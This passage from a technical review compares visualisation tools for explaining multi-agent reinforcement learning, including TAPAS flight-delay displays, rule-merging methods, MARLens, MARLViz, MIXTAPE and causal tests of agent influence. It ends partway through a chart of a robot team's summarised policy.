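The record of a simulated day has four dimensions: flights, sectors, time of day and rounds, which the displays label as numbered steps. Steps are easy to confuse with time of day, but each step produces a new version of the whole day's schedule, so a choice made at step 15 can change how many flights are due in a sector at three in the afternoon. No flat picture can show all four dimensions in full, so Andrienko and colleagues worked out which ones each question needs and summed over or restricted the rest.

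| View | Steps | Sectors | Flights | Time of day | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process view | All | Summed | Summed | Summed | Is the solution improving from step to step? |
| Schedule view (Solution Explorer's table) | A few selected | All | Summed | All | Where and when are there hotspots and delayed flights? |
| Sector history | All | One | Summed | All | How did the demand for this sector change? |
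| Timetable view (Sector Explorer's main panel) | One or two | One and its neighbours | All that cross the focus sector | All | Which flights use this sector, and when? |
| Flight history | All | Those on the flight's route | One | All | How did this flight's plan change? |

The process view uses bar charts, with one bar per step, to show the number of hotspots, the number of sectors that have any, the total delay, and the number of flights in each range of delay. In the published example, the number of hotspots falls almost to zero and then rises again, and there is a long period in which nothing changes. A developer would want to investigate both. However, the totals do not identify individual hotspots. A fall from 100 to 40 could mean that 60 disappeared, or that all 100 disappeared and 40 new ones formed.

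### A day in one table

Solution Explorer's table has a column for each sector and a row for each hourly counting period. The bar in each cell shows how many flights enter the sector in that period. If entries exceed 110% of capacity, a red line across the bar marks the capacity. In a sector with a capacity of 40, for example, the bar for 45 entries would extend slightly past a red line at 40. With 44 entries there would be no line, so the bar alone would not show how close the sector was to becoming a hotspot.

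Each bar is divided into segments shaded by delay, from light grey for flights that leave on time to darker grey for longer delays. The shading shows where delayed flights go, which may be far from the hotspot that delayed them. A flight held on the ground because of one crowded sector adds to the dark shading in every sector on its route. If it crosses five sectors, it counts in at least five cells, so a reader cannot estimate the number of delayed flights by adding up the cells.

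The table can show several versions of the schedule side by side. Andrienko and colleagues compare steps 0, 15 and 144 for a few sectors. In one sector, the original schedule has a hotspot between 13:00 and 14:00. By step 15 that hotspot is gone, but a new one has appeared between 15:00 and 15:40. At step 144 none of the selected sectors has a hotspot, and the bars are dark, which indicates delay. Comparing the three versions shows that the hotspot moved before it disappeared and that removing it added delay, which the final version alone would not show.

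Spanish airspace has about 280 sectors. If each had its own column on a screen 1,920 pixels wide, the columns would be less than seven pixels wide, or little more than two with three versions side by side. Users therefore have to select sectors or sort them, for instance by the number of hotspots at the start, the number over the whole process, or the total delay. They can also select all the sectors that share flights with a given one. The order affects what people notice. For example, a sector with one severe hotspot would appear far down a list sorted by the number of hotspots.

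### One sector and its neighbours

Sector Explorer's main panel shows time from left to right and gives each sector a horizontal band. The sector in focus has the tallest band. The upstream sectors, which flights come from directly, are above it, and the downstream sectors, which they enter next, are below. Each flight is a line across a band, starting when the flight enters the sector and ending when it leaves. Thin dashed lines join the parts of a flight's journey. Andrienko and colleagues took the idea from Étienne-Jules Marey's railway chart of the 1880s, which has stations down the side and shows trains as diagonal lines.

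This view keeps every flight identifiable but omits most of the airspace, so it doesn't show a delay that began three sectors away. Users can switch to a flight's complete route, but that display concentrates on the one flight.

*LiveGantt*, by Jo, Huh and colleagues, addresses a similar problem in manufacturing without restricting the view to a few machines. Its chart covers 3,404 tasks on 100 machines and combines similar bars around a chosen moment into larger ones. This keeps the whole factory visible but obscures individual tasks. Sector Explorer's restriction is probably the better compromise for a flow manager who needs to find out why a particular flight is late.

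Sector Explorer draws the hourly demand for each sector as overlapping bars behind the flights. The overlap matters because a count by clock hour can miss a hotspot that straddles two hours. In the earlier example, A and B were due at 10:40 and 10:45, and delaying C by 20 minutes, to 11:10, solved the problem when flights were counted by clock hour. But all three flights still enter between 10:20 and 11:20, and the sector admits only two an hour. C would have to enter at 11:40 or later, a delay of at least 50 minutes, to keep every one-hour window within the limit.

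Andrienko and colleagues let the user change how often a new counting window starts. For one sector, hourly starts revealed no hotspots. Starts every 30 minutes revealed one in the morning, and starts every 15 or 5 minutes revealed two more, in the afternoon and evening, but starts every 20 minutes revealed only the evening one. TAPAS started a window every 20 minutes when it counted hotspots, so its counts, including the number left after a solution, may also miss some that a finer setting would find.

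The same panel can compare two versions of the schedule. Solid and dashed lines show each changed flight before and after, and bars point up or down to show whether demand rose or fell. In the published comparison, one highlighted flight leaves 42 minutes later in the second version and crosses a different sequence of sectors.

### From a grey bar to flight IBE3340

The views are linked, so a user can go from the day's totals to a single flight. Selecting a step in the process view shows that step's schedule, and selecting a sector in the schedule opens its timetable. In Sector Explorer, users can then select the flights that were delayed between one solution and another and list them in a table.

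IBE3340, the flight whose 100-minute delay built up through 23 changes, is at the top of one such list. The list charts both the accumulated delay and the amount added at each step. The changes all fall within 28 steps, so the flight went without a new delay in only five of those steps. The total delay alone would not show this pattern, which has at least two possible causes. The flight may have faced one long hotspot that it could escape only gradually, or each small delay may have moved it into another crowded hour.

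The flight history view is meant to distinguish such cases. It draws every version of one flight's plan, so IBE3340's would show the original and 23 revisions. A part of the route is red if the sector has a hotspot when the flight is due there. A short mark to its left shows whether the sector had one at the previous step. A blue mark followed by a red line means a hotspot has appeared, red followed by blue means it has gone, and red followed by red means it has persisted. If IBE3340 had faced one long hotspot, red would follow red in the same sector for many revisions.

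In their example of this view, Andrienko and colleagues found three final delays that seemed excessive because the flight was no longer in any hotspot. They suggest that such a finding could point to a fault in the method. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the view does not prove it. The network chooses according to expected future reward, so it might delay a flight to avoid a hotspot that other flights might cause later. The view shows only the hotspots present at each step, and other flights' changes may have caused or removed them. The user has to return to the timetable to check.

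### Reading explanations side by side

For a selected flight, TAPAS also puts the explanations into a table. Each row is a decision at one step. The "Action" column gives the delay added, and the other columns are features, such as the number of hotspots. Each cell graphically shows the interval that the tree required and the flight's actual value. The table lines up the reasons without summarising them, so a reader can scan one feature down many decisions.

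Kravaris and colleagues intend the table for checking consistency, on the assumption that similar conditions should lead to similar actions. An invented extract shows how this works, with actual values in brackets:

| Step | Added delay (min) | Number of hotspots | Existing delay (min) | Period of first hotspot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2–4 (3) | 0–20 (12) | 25–27 (26) |
| 11 | 5 | 2–4 (3) | 0–20 (17) | 25–27 (26) |
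| 12 | 0 | 2–4 (3) | 20–30 (22) | 25–27 (26) |

The first two decisions are consistent because the agent takes the same action under similar conditions. At step 12 the action changes, and the only visible difference is that the existing delay has passed 20 minutes. If the existing delay had stayed within the same interval, the change in action would have been an apparent inconsistency for the reader to investigate.

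The rows for steps 10 and 11 come from the tree for adding five minutes, and the row for step 12 comes from the tree for adding nothing, so their intervals are not two branches of one rule. When the actions differ, comparing the actual values is safer than comparing the intervals, though the network's choice may have depended on a feature that neither path tested. A switch from five minutes to four may also mean very little if the network scored the two options almost equally.

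Some experimental evidence supports the layout. *Re-interpreting rules interpretability* (Adilova, Kamp and colleagues, 2023) cites a comparison of four ways to display rules, which found that people did better when conditions on the same feature were lined up. Drawing the conditions instead of writing them also helped, though less. The experiments used small sets of rules, so they are stronger evidence for the IBE3340 table than for a table covering the whole airspace.

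The table also covers only one flight at a time. It can show whether IBE3340 was treated similarly at steps 10 and 11, but not whether another airline's flight was treated the same way in the same situation. Checking this would require comparing explanations across flights or reading the trees.

### Merging rules into fewer, rougher ones

Each path through a decision tree is a rule, and a large tree may contain hundreds of them. Adilova and colleagues reduce their number by repeatedly merging the two most similar rules that make the same prediction. The merged rules serve only to describe the original rules, not to make decisions, and the user chooses how rough the description can be.

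Suppose, for illustration, that a mimic model predicts the action directly and contains the first three rules below.

| Rule | Number of hotspots | Existing delay (min) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 0–10 | Add 5 minutes |
| 2 | 3 | 5–20 | Add 5 minutes |
| 3 | 3 | 0–4 | Add nothing |
| 1 and 2 merged | 1–3 | 0–20 | Add 5 minutes |

The distance between two rules is the sum of their distances on each feature. For a numerical feature, this is

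(|low₁ − low₂| + |high₁ − high₂|) / (2 × the feature's full range)

If existing delay can range from 0 to 100 minutes, rules 1 and 2 differ by (5 + 10)/200 = 0.075 on delay. If the number of hotspots can range from 0 to 10, they differ by (2 + 1)/20 = 0.15 on hotspots, so the total distance between the rules is 0.225.

On each feature, the merged rule takes the smallest interval that contains both original intervals. If only one of the two rules has a condition on a feature, the merged rule drops that condition. Merging therefore often shortens the rules as well as reducing their number.

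Here the merged rule also covers rule 3, which recommends the opposite action. Adilova and colleagues measure agreement with a coherence coefficient, the share of the rules inside the merged one that make the same prediction. Here it is 2/3 (0.67). The user sets the minimum coefficient. If the minimum were 0.75, the program would reject the merger, and if it were 0.6, the program would accept it and keep rule 3 as an exception. The program then looks for the next closest pair, and stops when no merger meets the minimum.

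Coherence counts only rules that lie completely inside the merged one. The merged rule also covers flights with one or two hotspots and 15 minutes of delay, which rules 1 and 2 don't cover. A rule that only partly overlaps this area could make a different prediction there without lowering coherence. Adilova and colleagues therefore also check fidelity by comparing the predictions of the merged and original rules on real cases.

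They tested the method on foetal heart recordings, credit applications and the properties of materials. The table gives the results for the first two.

| Model | Original rules | Rules at minimum coherence 0.8 | Fidelity | Rules at minimum coherence 0.6 | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings, 3 classes | 109 | 87 | 0.98 | 54 | 0.90 |
| Heart recordings, 10 classes | 202 | 177 | 0.98 | 139 | 0.85 |
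| Credit applications, 2 classes | 384 | 293 | 0.91 | 158 | 0.73 |

Mild merging loses little fidelity but also removes few rules. Halving the number of rules lowers fidelity by ten points in the first model and changes more than a quarter of all predictions in the credit model, which has only two possible answers. In the credit model, rules with opposite outcomes often differed in a single condition, so widening one rule easily took in cases that belonged to another. A tree that has already been pruned leaves even less room for merging. One heavily pruned version of the heart model had 26 rules, and the method could reduce them only to 21.

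These figures measure how often the merged rules agree with the original rules. If the original rules imitate a network, the errors can add up. For example, if the original rules match the network in 95% of cases and the merged rules match the original rules in 90%, the merged rules might match the network in as few as 85%.

The credit data also show why users need access to exceptions. One merged rule implied that an applicant could turn a refusal into an approval by raising a particular risk score. But under one of the original rules merged into it, applicants whose score was already high were refused, so someone who read only the merged rule would have received bad advice. Adilova and colleagues let users open a merged rule and see all the originals it replaced, including those that conflict with it.

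### Why delay values are hard to merge

The TAPAS trees predict Q-values instead of actions, so the materials test is the closer comparison. When predictions are numbers, the method merges rules whose predictions lie within a chosen tolerance, and the merged rule predicts a range. The materials model had 396 rules with predictions between 0 and about 0.77. A tolerance of 0.05 reduced them to 104 without allowing any exceptions, and a tolerance of 0.35 reduced them to 11. But each of those 11 rules may predict a range that covers almost half the scale.

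Adilova and colleagues started from such a rough description. They selected one of the 11 rules, which covered 133 original rules, and merged those originals again with a tolerance of 0.15 into nine rules. They then merged 77 originals with low predictions, using a tolerance of about 0.07, and again got nine. At each stage the reader has only about ten rules to consider, and the predictions become narrower.

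This approach is harder to apply to flights because the values of two delay options may be very close. A tolerance of 5 is small relative to Q-values of around 200, but it would still erase the difference that decided whether the flight waited. A tolerance small enough to preserve these differences would probably leave most of the rules unmerged. Merging rules by the actions the trees recommend, rather than the values they predict, would avoid this problem but lose any indication of how close the decision was. The published program is called TapasExplTreeViewer, but the tests in the paper do not include flights.

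### Overviews of rules

Later work leaves the rules intact and summarises where they apply. *Interactive Visual Exploration of Rule-Based Model Logic* (Andrienko, Andrienko and Kathirgamanathan, 2026) presents RuleSense, which divides each feature's range into a few intervals and colours each interval by the number of rules that include it. It does this separately for each predicted outcome. Such a display could show that most rules for adding ten minutes of delay require several hotspots and that a few require none. The user could then filter for those few and read them in full.

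RuleSense also looks for groups of conditions that tend to occur together, using topic modelling, a technique developed for finding themes in collections of documents. RuleSense treats each rule as a document and each condition as a word. This can reveal a theme even if no single rule contains all its conditions. If many rules combine a morning hotspot with a short flight, and many others combine a short flight with a low existing delay, the three conditions may form one theme although all three rarely appear in the same rule. A rule can belong partly to several themes.

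Another function searches for rules that contradict one another. Such rules are common in random forests, which combine many separately trained trees, and RuleSense was demonstrated mainly on these models. In a single decision tree, every case reaches exactly one leaf, so the rules of one TAPAS tree cannot contradict each other. The search would be more useful after merging, because merged rules can overlap even though the original ones did not.

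*Visual exploration of Machine Learning model behavior with hierarchical surrogate rule sets* instead proposes arranging the rules of a mimic model in a hierarchy, because an unstructured list of rules is hard to read. Such systems simplify the model to make it manageable, but RuleSense's designers object that simplification often removes statistically weak rules that matter to an expert. In air traffic, such a rule might apply only on a few exceptionally busy mornings.

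RuleSense can work without data on the cases the rules apply to, so an outside auditor who has the model but not the traffic records can still use it. Without that data, though, its overview counts rules rather than decisions, so fifty rules that each affect one flight a year would look more important than one rule that delays a hundred flights every day. The evaluation was also small, with four machine learning experts assessing RuleSense and one epidemiologist using it on a model of the COVID-19 pandemic.

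## How do displays show agents affecting one another?

The TAPAS timetable shows which flights were in the same sector at the same time, but it cannot show that one flight's delay caused another's. Other designers draw the relations between agents directly, usually as lines or clusters. A line or cluster may mean that agents are close together, behave alike or exchange messages, or that one changes what another does. Only the last of these is influence, and it is by far the hardest to measure.

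The most detailed attempt comes from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MARLens*, whose display covers the traffic lights at four intersections.

### Four intersections

Each agent controls the traffic lights at one intersection in a two-by-two grid. Zhang and colleagues label the intersections A0, A1, B0 and B1 and name each road after its start and end, so road A1A0 carries vehicles from A1 to A0. Every 10 seconds, each agent gives a green light to either north–south or west–east traffic. If it switches, all its lights stay red for the first three seconds so that the intersection can clear. Vehicles only drive straight.

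The reward for intersection *i* is

Rewardᵢ = −(1 × Queueᵢ + 2 × δᵢ)

where Queueᵢ is the total queue on the roads into the intersection, and δᵢ is 1 if the agent switches its lights and 0 if it does not. An agent with a queue of 12 that switches gets −14, so a switch costs as much as two more units of queue. Zhang and colleagues write that the reward includes the queues of the whole network, but their formula counts only the agent's own. On that formula, an agent earns nothing directly by sparing its neighbour a queue.

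The four agents were trained with MADDPG, a form of centralised training with decentralised execution. Each agent has an actor network, which picks actions from local observations, and a critic network, which scores those actions using the observations and action probabilities of all four agents. The scores guide the actor's training, and the critic is not used once training ends.

Training took about 50 episodes of 1,600 simulated seconds, each divided into four equal stages. In the first stage, traffic flows only west–east, at 1,800 vehicles an hour. In the second, it flows only north–south at the same rate. In the third, 1,800 vehicles an hour travel west–east and 600 north–south, and the fourth swaps these two rates. The test episode uses the same traffic as training, so it does not show how well the agents would handle unfamiliar traffic.

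### From a training run to one signal change

MARLens has a table that ranks episodes by reward, queue length, average travel time or speed loss. A developer can use it to find the episode where training improved or went wrong.

When the user opens an episode, a scatter plot shows its traffic, with one point per time step. The t-SNE algorithm places points with similar traffic conditions close together. When the user draws a loop around some points, a small map shows how likely each agent was to give each direction a green light at those time steps, with larger wedges for higher probabilities.

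For single time steps, the display arranges the four agents as arcs of a ring. Each agent's states appear as points inside the ring, and coloured bands beside the ring show which direction had a green light and when. Selecting a moment opens the agent's decision trees, one fitted to the actor's choices and one to the critic's scores. Users can save these trees as snapshots and compare them. They can also replay the traffic from that moment and slow it to a tenth of normal speed.

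MARLens shows the relations between agents as a chord diagram in the ring. A chord from A1 to A0 means that some of A1's features affect A0's decisions, and its width shows how many. Bars around the outside show each feature's importance, which MARLens measures with Shapley values.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

A Shapley value is one input's share of the difference between a model's output for a particular case and its average output. To calculate it, a program reveals the inputs to the model one at a time and records how much the output changes when each one appears. It does this for every possible order and takes the average. For input *i*, the formula is

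φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S is the set of inputs revealed before *i*, and v(S) is the output when the model has only those. For inputs still hidden, the program usually fills in values from other recorded moments and averages the results.

Suppose A0's critic had only two inputs, the queue at A0 and the signal at A1.

| Inputs revealed | Critic's output |
|---|---|
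| Neither | −10 |
| Queue at A0 | −14 |
| Signal at A1 | −12 |
| Both | −20 |

If the queue comes first, it lowers the output by 4, and the signal then lowers it by 6. In the reverse order, the signal lowers it by 2 and the queue by 8. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of −6 for the queue and −4 for the signal, which together account for the whole drop from −10 to −20.

Two inputs give four combinations to evaluate, and each further input doubles the number. The 81 inputs per flight in the later air traffic system would give about 2.4 × 10²⁴ combinations. Training slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2025) list the amount of computation as a drawback and note that people often use approximations such as SHAP, as MARLens does.

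In the example, A1's signal gets a share of −4 because the critic's output changes with that input. This does not show that A0 acted differently because of A1. Filling in hidden inputs with values from other moments can also create combinations that never occur, such as a long queue at A0 paired with a signal that A1 shows only when the roads are empty. The more closely the agents' situations are correlated, the more of these artificial cases enter the average.

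### Three experts use the display

Zhang and colleagues had three experts use the system. The first, a professor who develops such models, compared the start and end of training. In the first episode, the wedges on the map were almost equal, which indicated that the agents were choosing nearly at random. By the last episode, all four agents gave green to west–east traffic when only west–east vehicles were arriving. In the final stage, the lights at A1 stayed green for the heavier north–south flow until a queue built up on the other roads.

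In the second case, another professor noticed that many of the tallest bars for an agent had other agents' colours, and took this as a sign of cooperation. She then looked at second 1,000, when similar numbers of vehicles were waiting in A0's two directions. The widest chord ran from A1 to A0, and A0's critic tree mainly tested features related to A1, including its probability of giving green to west–east traffic. She concluded that A0 chose west–east because any vehicles it released north–south would have added to the congestion at A1.

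That conclusion is doubtful. A0's actor picks the action using only local observations, so A1's choice at that moment was not among its inputs. The critic may have shaped A0's general behavior during training, but it did not choose the action at second 1,000. Under the published formula, A0 also gains nothing from a shorter queue at A1, unless the queue would otherwise extend back far enough to block A0. A1's signal may matter to the critic simply because it helps predict how many vehicles will soon reach A0. If A0's light was already green for west–east traffic, the penalty for switching could also explain the choice.

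In the third case, a specialist in multi-agent control noticed that episode 17 had the lowest speed loss of the training run but not the best reward. He found that A1 and B1 had kept the west–east lights green throughout. Most west–east vehicles moved freely, which kept the speed loss low, while the north–south queues grew. The replay showed north–south vehicles stuck inside the intersections, where they also held up west–east traffic. The replay is better evidence of this effect than any chord, because the viewer can watch the blockage form.

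The specialist also found a few vehicles stranded on the road A1B1 during the test episode. Chords ran to B1 from both A1 and B0, but B1's trees were more useful because A1B1 was missing from them. The actor's tree tested only the traffic on C1B1, an empty road into the same intersection. The specialist inferred that the agents neglect minor flows and suggested adding waiting time to the reward or limiting how long a light can stay the same.

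His advice is sensible, but the trees are mimic models, and Zhang and colleagues do not report their fidelity. The actor might respond to vehicles on A1B1 even though its tree does not. Adding ten vehicles to that road in the actor's input would quickly test this.

### Interviews and student ratings

Six experts, including the three above, each explored MARLens for about an hour and then gave a half-hour interview. They found it useful and more informative than the line charts they normally rely on, though some of the drawings were hard to understand at first. One wanted the symbol for a state to look like a real intersection. All six had helped set the requirements for MARLens, so their approval is weaker evidence than approval from outsiders would be.

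The user study involved 10 traffic-engineering students, nine master's and one doctoral, though the paper gives the total as 12 in one place. After a 20-minute demonstration and some practice, they described the course of training, explored the last episode, including the relationships among the agents, and explained one decision. They then rated the system from 1 to 7, and the average rating on every question was above 5.7.

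These ratings show that the students liked the system. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the students completed the tasks correctly, and no comparison group did the same tasks with other tools. They say that no directly comparable system exists, but the traffic replay with ordinary line charts could have served as a baseline. Without scored answers, nobody can tell how many students read a chord as proof that one intersection had changed another's behaviour. If a professor with more than ten years in the field could make this mistake, students probably could too.

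Four agents also fit easily on a screen. They have 12 possible directed links, while 100 agents have 9,900 and the 6,700 flights of a TAPAS day have almost 45 million. Zhang and colleagues say that their layout can take more agents "to some extent" and that larger networks need better strategies. Designers of a display for a city would have to choose which links to leave out. Keeping only the widest chords would favour neighbours that share many features over a single connection that matters a great deal.

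### Agents that behave alike

MARLViz shows many more agents by comparing their behaviour instead of drawing links between them. In *A Visual Analytics System to Understand Behaviors of Multi Agents*, Lee, Rhee and Shin (2024) applied it to 216 agents in 72 versions of the snake game, in which snakes move around a grid and eat fruit. The versions differ in game mode, number of agents, and the rewards attached to time and death.

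The system records each agent's actions and events step by step and feeds them into an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the original from that list. The system uses the list as the agent's feature vector and reduces it to two dimensions to show each agent as a point on a scatter plot, where agents with similar records lie close together. The user marks a cluster by eye, and pie charts and a heatmap show which settings its agents came from.

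Lee and colleagues found that the agents in a cluster tended to share settings. They also describe one kind of game in which the snakes mostly went straight, ate often and covered a large part of the map, and another in which they turned more, ate less and stayed in a smaller area. This usage scenario is the poster's only evaluation. There is no user study and no measure of how well the two-dimensional plot preserves the original similarities.

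Points close together on the plot represent agents that behave similarly, whether or not they ever met. With an average of three agents per game, only about 1% of all pairs of agents ever shared a game. Two snakes that spent a game blocking each other may lie far apart on the plot.

MARLViz shows interactions within a game through a heatmap of the snakes' paths and a line chart of their rewards. Each snake has its own colour on the heatmap, which is stronger where the snake went more often. The heatmap doesn't show timing, so two trails through the same square may mean a near collision or two visits a minute apart. The line chart shows the order of events, but users still have to work out whether one snake's move led to another's.

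The comparison of settings comes closer to a causal test, because Lee and colleagues chose the settings themselves. If snakes trained in games of four consistently turn more than snakes trained in games of two, with everything else equal, the number of snakes is probably part of the reason. This would show that the number of agents affects training, but not which snake affected which. Each setting would also need several training runs, because two runs with the same settings can produce different behaviour.

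### Rewards, state machines and activations

*MIXTAPE* is an open-source platform that combines several kinds of analysis. Kitware, a software company, developed it with Penn State University in a US Army programme and has focused on the strategy game StarCraft II. The platform's web interface can play two episodes side by side, chart each agent's rewards and show groups of agents that seem to coordinate.

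The charts use reward decomposition, which splits the reward into one component for each objective. A designer can split Q-values the same way. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) describes an experiment in which a game-playing agent had a separate Q-value for each reward component and chose the action with the highest total. A bar chart showed the separate values. For example, if advancing scores 6 for navigation and −2 for combat, and attacking scores 1 and 2, the agent advances because the total for advancing is 4 and the total for attacking is 3.

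MIXTAPE charts each agent's reward components through an episode, so a user can see when an agent gives up progress towards its objective to fight. The charts show less clearly which agents helped others. If a team of five shares a reward for destroying a target, all five agents' charts rise together, even if one agent did all the shooting.

Credit assignment is the problem of dividing a team's reward among its members. The method in *Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* (2025) measures how much information an agent's action carries about the change in each part of the state, given the other agents' actions. If the amount exceeds a threshold, that part of the state belongs to the action's scope. For example, a robot's walking has little effect on other robots' positions, so those positions would fall outside its scope. A display could use these scopes to show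 which agents probably contributed to a reward.

MIXTAPE also summarises policies as state machines, which are diagrams whose arrows show the events that lead from one phase of behaviour to the next. A unit might go from "advance" to "attack" when an enemy comes into range, and to "retreat" when its health is low. An arrow concerns another agent only if its event does, as in "retreat when an ally retreats". Kitware reports that these diagrams were especially valuable for understanding failures.

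To show coordination, MIXTAPE groups agents by their networks' activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. Kitware says it extended a method for pairs of human brains to any number of players. *Symbolic dynamics of joint brain states during dyadic coordination* (2024) describes the original method, which assigns each person's brain activity to one of a few states and combines the two states into a joint symbol, such as XY when one person is in state X and the other in Y. Most pairs showed the same symbols whether they moved in step or in alternation, and the two conditions differed mainly in how one symbol followed another. If the same is true of agents, the sequence of groupings may reveal more about coordination than a single grouping does.

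Similar activations can also arise without coordination. Two agents that share a network and see the same enemy will have similar activations even if neither affects the other. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a shared network's activations into two clusters and compares these with the agents' choices to cooperate or defect. Under strong exploration, activations could still form neat clusters that did not separate the two actions, so agents in the same cluster may not be doing the same thing.

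A better test applies the method to agents whose true groups are known. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) does this by linking the rewards of some agents, then moving two of them to the opposite groups after 10,000 episodes. Its method measures the mutual information between every pair of agents' activations, which is how much one set of activations reveals about the other. It then looks for the split that best divides the agents. But because mutual information is the same in both directions, even a perfect grouping would not show which agents led and which followed.

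Kitware, which developed MIXTAPE, mentions controlled user studies in its account of the development but gives no results from them. The account therefore contains no independent or experimental evidence that these charts help commanders understand their agents.

### Messages that nobody uses

Communication seems to show influence more directly, because a display can record the messages agents send each other. Shi, Zhang, Liang and Seng published MADDPGViz in 2023. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a tool for analysing how agents train in a two-dimensional world where they communicate. They object that it mostly displays data collected during training and does not explain decisions. They make the same objection to TAPAS, but the objection is less fair there, since TAPAS's trees do explain individual delays.

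A recorded message does not show that the receiver used it. Researchers distinguish positive signalling, in which a message correlates with what the sender observes or intends to do, from positive listening, in which the receiver changes its behaviour or beliefs in response. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) reports that agents sometimes learn to signal without learning to listen. For example, a robot might send "red" whenever it sees a red marker, and its partner might always go to the marker. If the partner can also see the marker, it might go there even without the message.

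To find out whether one agent's message affects another's next action, an experimenter has to change the message. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) recommends such interventions and proposes a measure of the effect, called the causal influence of communication. Suppose the partner goes to the marker with a probability of 0.9 after "red". If the probability is still 0.9 after "blue", with everything else the same, changing the message had no effect. If it falls to 0.2, the partner was listening. A review, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), reports that, of the proposed measures, only high causal influence is both necessary and sufficient to show listening.

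This test takes little compute because it needs only the receiver's network and a different input. It doesn't apply to TAPAS, where flights send no messages and affect one another only by taking up space in sectors. An experimenter would instead have to change a flight's action and recalculate the traffic.

### Moving together

The four intersections in MARLens illustrate why correlated behaviour does not establish influence. If each agent attended only to its own queue, every agent would give green to west–east in nearly all of its 40 decisions in the first stage, when all traffic runs west–east. In the second stage, every agent would do the opposite. Any two agents would agree in almost all 80 decisions because of the traffic schedule, even though neither affected the other.

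The schedule is a confounder, a variable that affects both of the things being compared. Training time can be another. *Visualizing the Evolution of Multi-agent Game-playing Behaviors* (Agarwal, Latif and colleagues, 2022) displays the correlations among measures of a team's behaviour and results as it learns the game Pommerman. Two of these measures could rise together because one contributes to the other, or because the team gets better at everything with practice.

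One agent can also influence another without their choices being correlated. Suppose flight C copies flight A's choice on stormy days and does the opposite on clear days. If half the days are stormy and A waits half the time in either weather, C waits equally often whether A waits or leaves. Their choices are uncorrelated overall, even though A's choice determines C's every day. A display that linked only strongly correlated agents would not link A and C.

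*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) uses statistical methods to try to remove confounding from recorded data on MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game in which two players each control many units. Its display is a graph whose nodes are mostly counts, such as the number of workers a player has or the number of barracks the enemy has. For every ordered pair of nodes, a model predicts the next change in the second from the first, taking all the other nodes into account. The program then compares the predictions for two values of the first node and draws an arrow if the middle 95% of the estimated effects lie entirely above or below zero.

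Unlike correlations, the arrows have a direction, and they account for every confounder in the graph. They can mislead if the graph omits one. Unit counts, for instance, don't include where the units are. If an enemy force near the base caused a player both to build archers and to lose workers, the graph could wrongly show archers causing the loss. Its nodes also represent types of unit, so it could not identify the individual archer that saved the base.

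Researchers have proposed measures of how one agent affects another, to help agents take account of each other during training. *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the impact of agent *j* on agent *k* by comparing *k*'s situation with what it would have been without *j*. Because estimating that alternative situation in full may not be practical, the method compares simplified predictions from a learned model. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes agents that each learn a model of the others' policies and use it to predict how their own action would change the others' actions. A display could use either measure to set the width of a line between two agents, but both are model estimates, so the width could be wrong if the model is inaccurate.

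### Changing one action

When the agents run in a simulator, an experimenter can test how one agent affects the others instead of estimating it. The experimenter returns to a chosen moment, forces one agent to take a different action, runs the simulation forward and sees which other agents then act differently. Both runs must use the same vehicle arrivals and the same random numbers, or they may differ by chance. If these conditions aren't met, the experimenter has to repeat both versions many times and compare the averages.

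| Display | Agents shown | What a link or cluster means | Changes one action and reruns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS timetable | All flights through one sector | The same flight passes through both sectors | No |
| MARLens | 4 intersections | One agent's features affect another's decision model | No |
| MARLViz | 216 snakes in 72 games | Similar actions and events | No, but compares agents trained with different settings |
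| MIXTAPE | Teams of varying size | Similar network activations | None described |
| Agarwal and colleagues | A Pommerman team | Correlated measures of behaviour and results | None described |
| CausalXRL | 2 players with many units | Estimated effect of one count on another | No, estimates effects from recorded games |

MARLens already has most of what the test requires. It stores the trained networks, runs a traffic simulator and can start a replay from a selected moment. Users can pause, restart or slow the traffic, but the published design has no control for changing a signal. Each of the four agents makes 160 decisions in an episode, and each decision has one alternative, so testing every alternative would take 640 reruns. A first check of the professor's conclusion about second 1,000 would take one rerun, in which the experimenter would force A1 to give north–south traffic a green light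 and see whether A0's later choices changed.

The same exhaustive test is impractical for TAPAS. With up to 964,800 decisions and ten alternatives to each, it could require more than 9.6 million reruns, many of them covering most of a day. A flow manager could still test a single suspicious delay, and a program could test a sample of decisions.

As with the question of why flight C could not leave on time, the experimenter has to decide whether the other agents may respond in a rerun. A rerun that holds A and B to their original choices cannot show any influence on them. If they can choose again and one of them waits in C's place, the sector's total would not change, even though C's departure delayed another flight.

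## How can a joint policy be summarised or questioned?

A rerun tests one decision at a time. Someone working alongside a team of agents usually first wants a summary of what the team will probably do, in what order, and which agents will act together. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) compute such a summary from recordings of trained agents and use the same recordings to answer users' questions.

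### From recordings to a chart

In their main example, a drone and two ground robots have three tasks. Rescuing a victim takes the drone and one ground robot, and removing an obstacle takes both ground robots. Any robot can fight the fire, but a wall and the obstacle block the way to it.

Boggess and colleagues reduce each robot's situation to six yes/no features, which record whether it has detected each task and whether it has completed it. Three robots could produce 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations of these features, but the trained robots reached only 63. The program runs the policy and counts how often each combination changes to another, producing a graph with 63 states and 577 transitions. Users choose the features, and a summary or answer cannot include anything they leave out, such as battery level.

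A graph of this size is too complicated to read, so the program looks for the most probable route from the start to a state in which the robots have finished every task. A route's probability is the product of its transition probabilities. If each transition has a length of −log(probability), the most probable route is also the shortest, and a standard shortest-path algorithm can find it. In the example, this route passes through eight states. The program then charts only the moments when robots complete a task.

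| Robot | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Rescue victim | – | Fight fire |
| Ground robot 1 | – | Remove obstacle | – |
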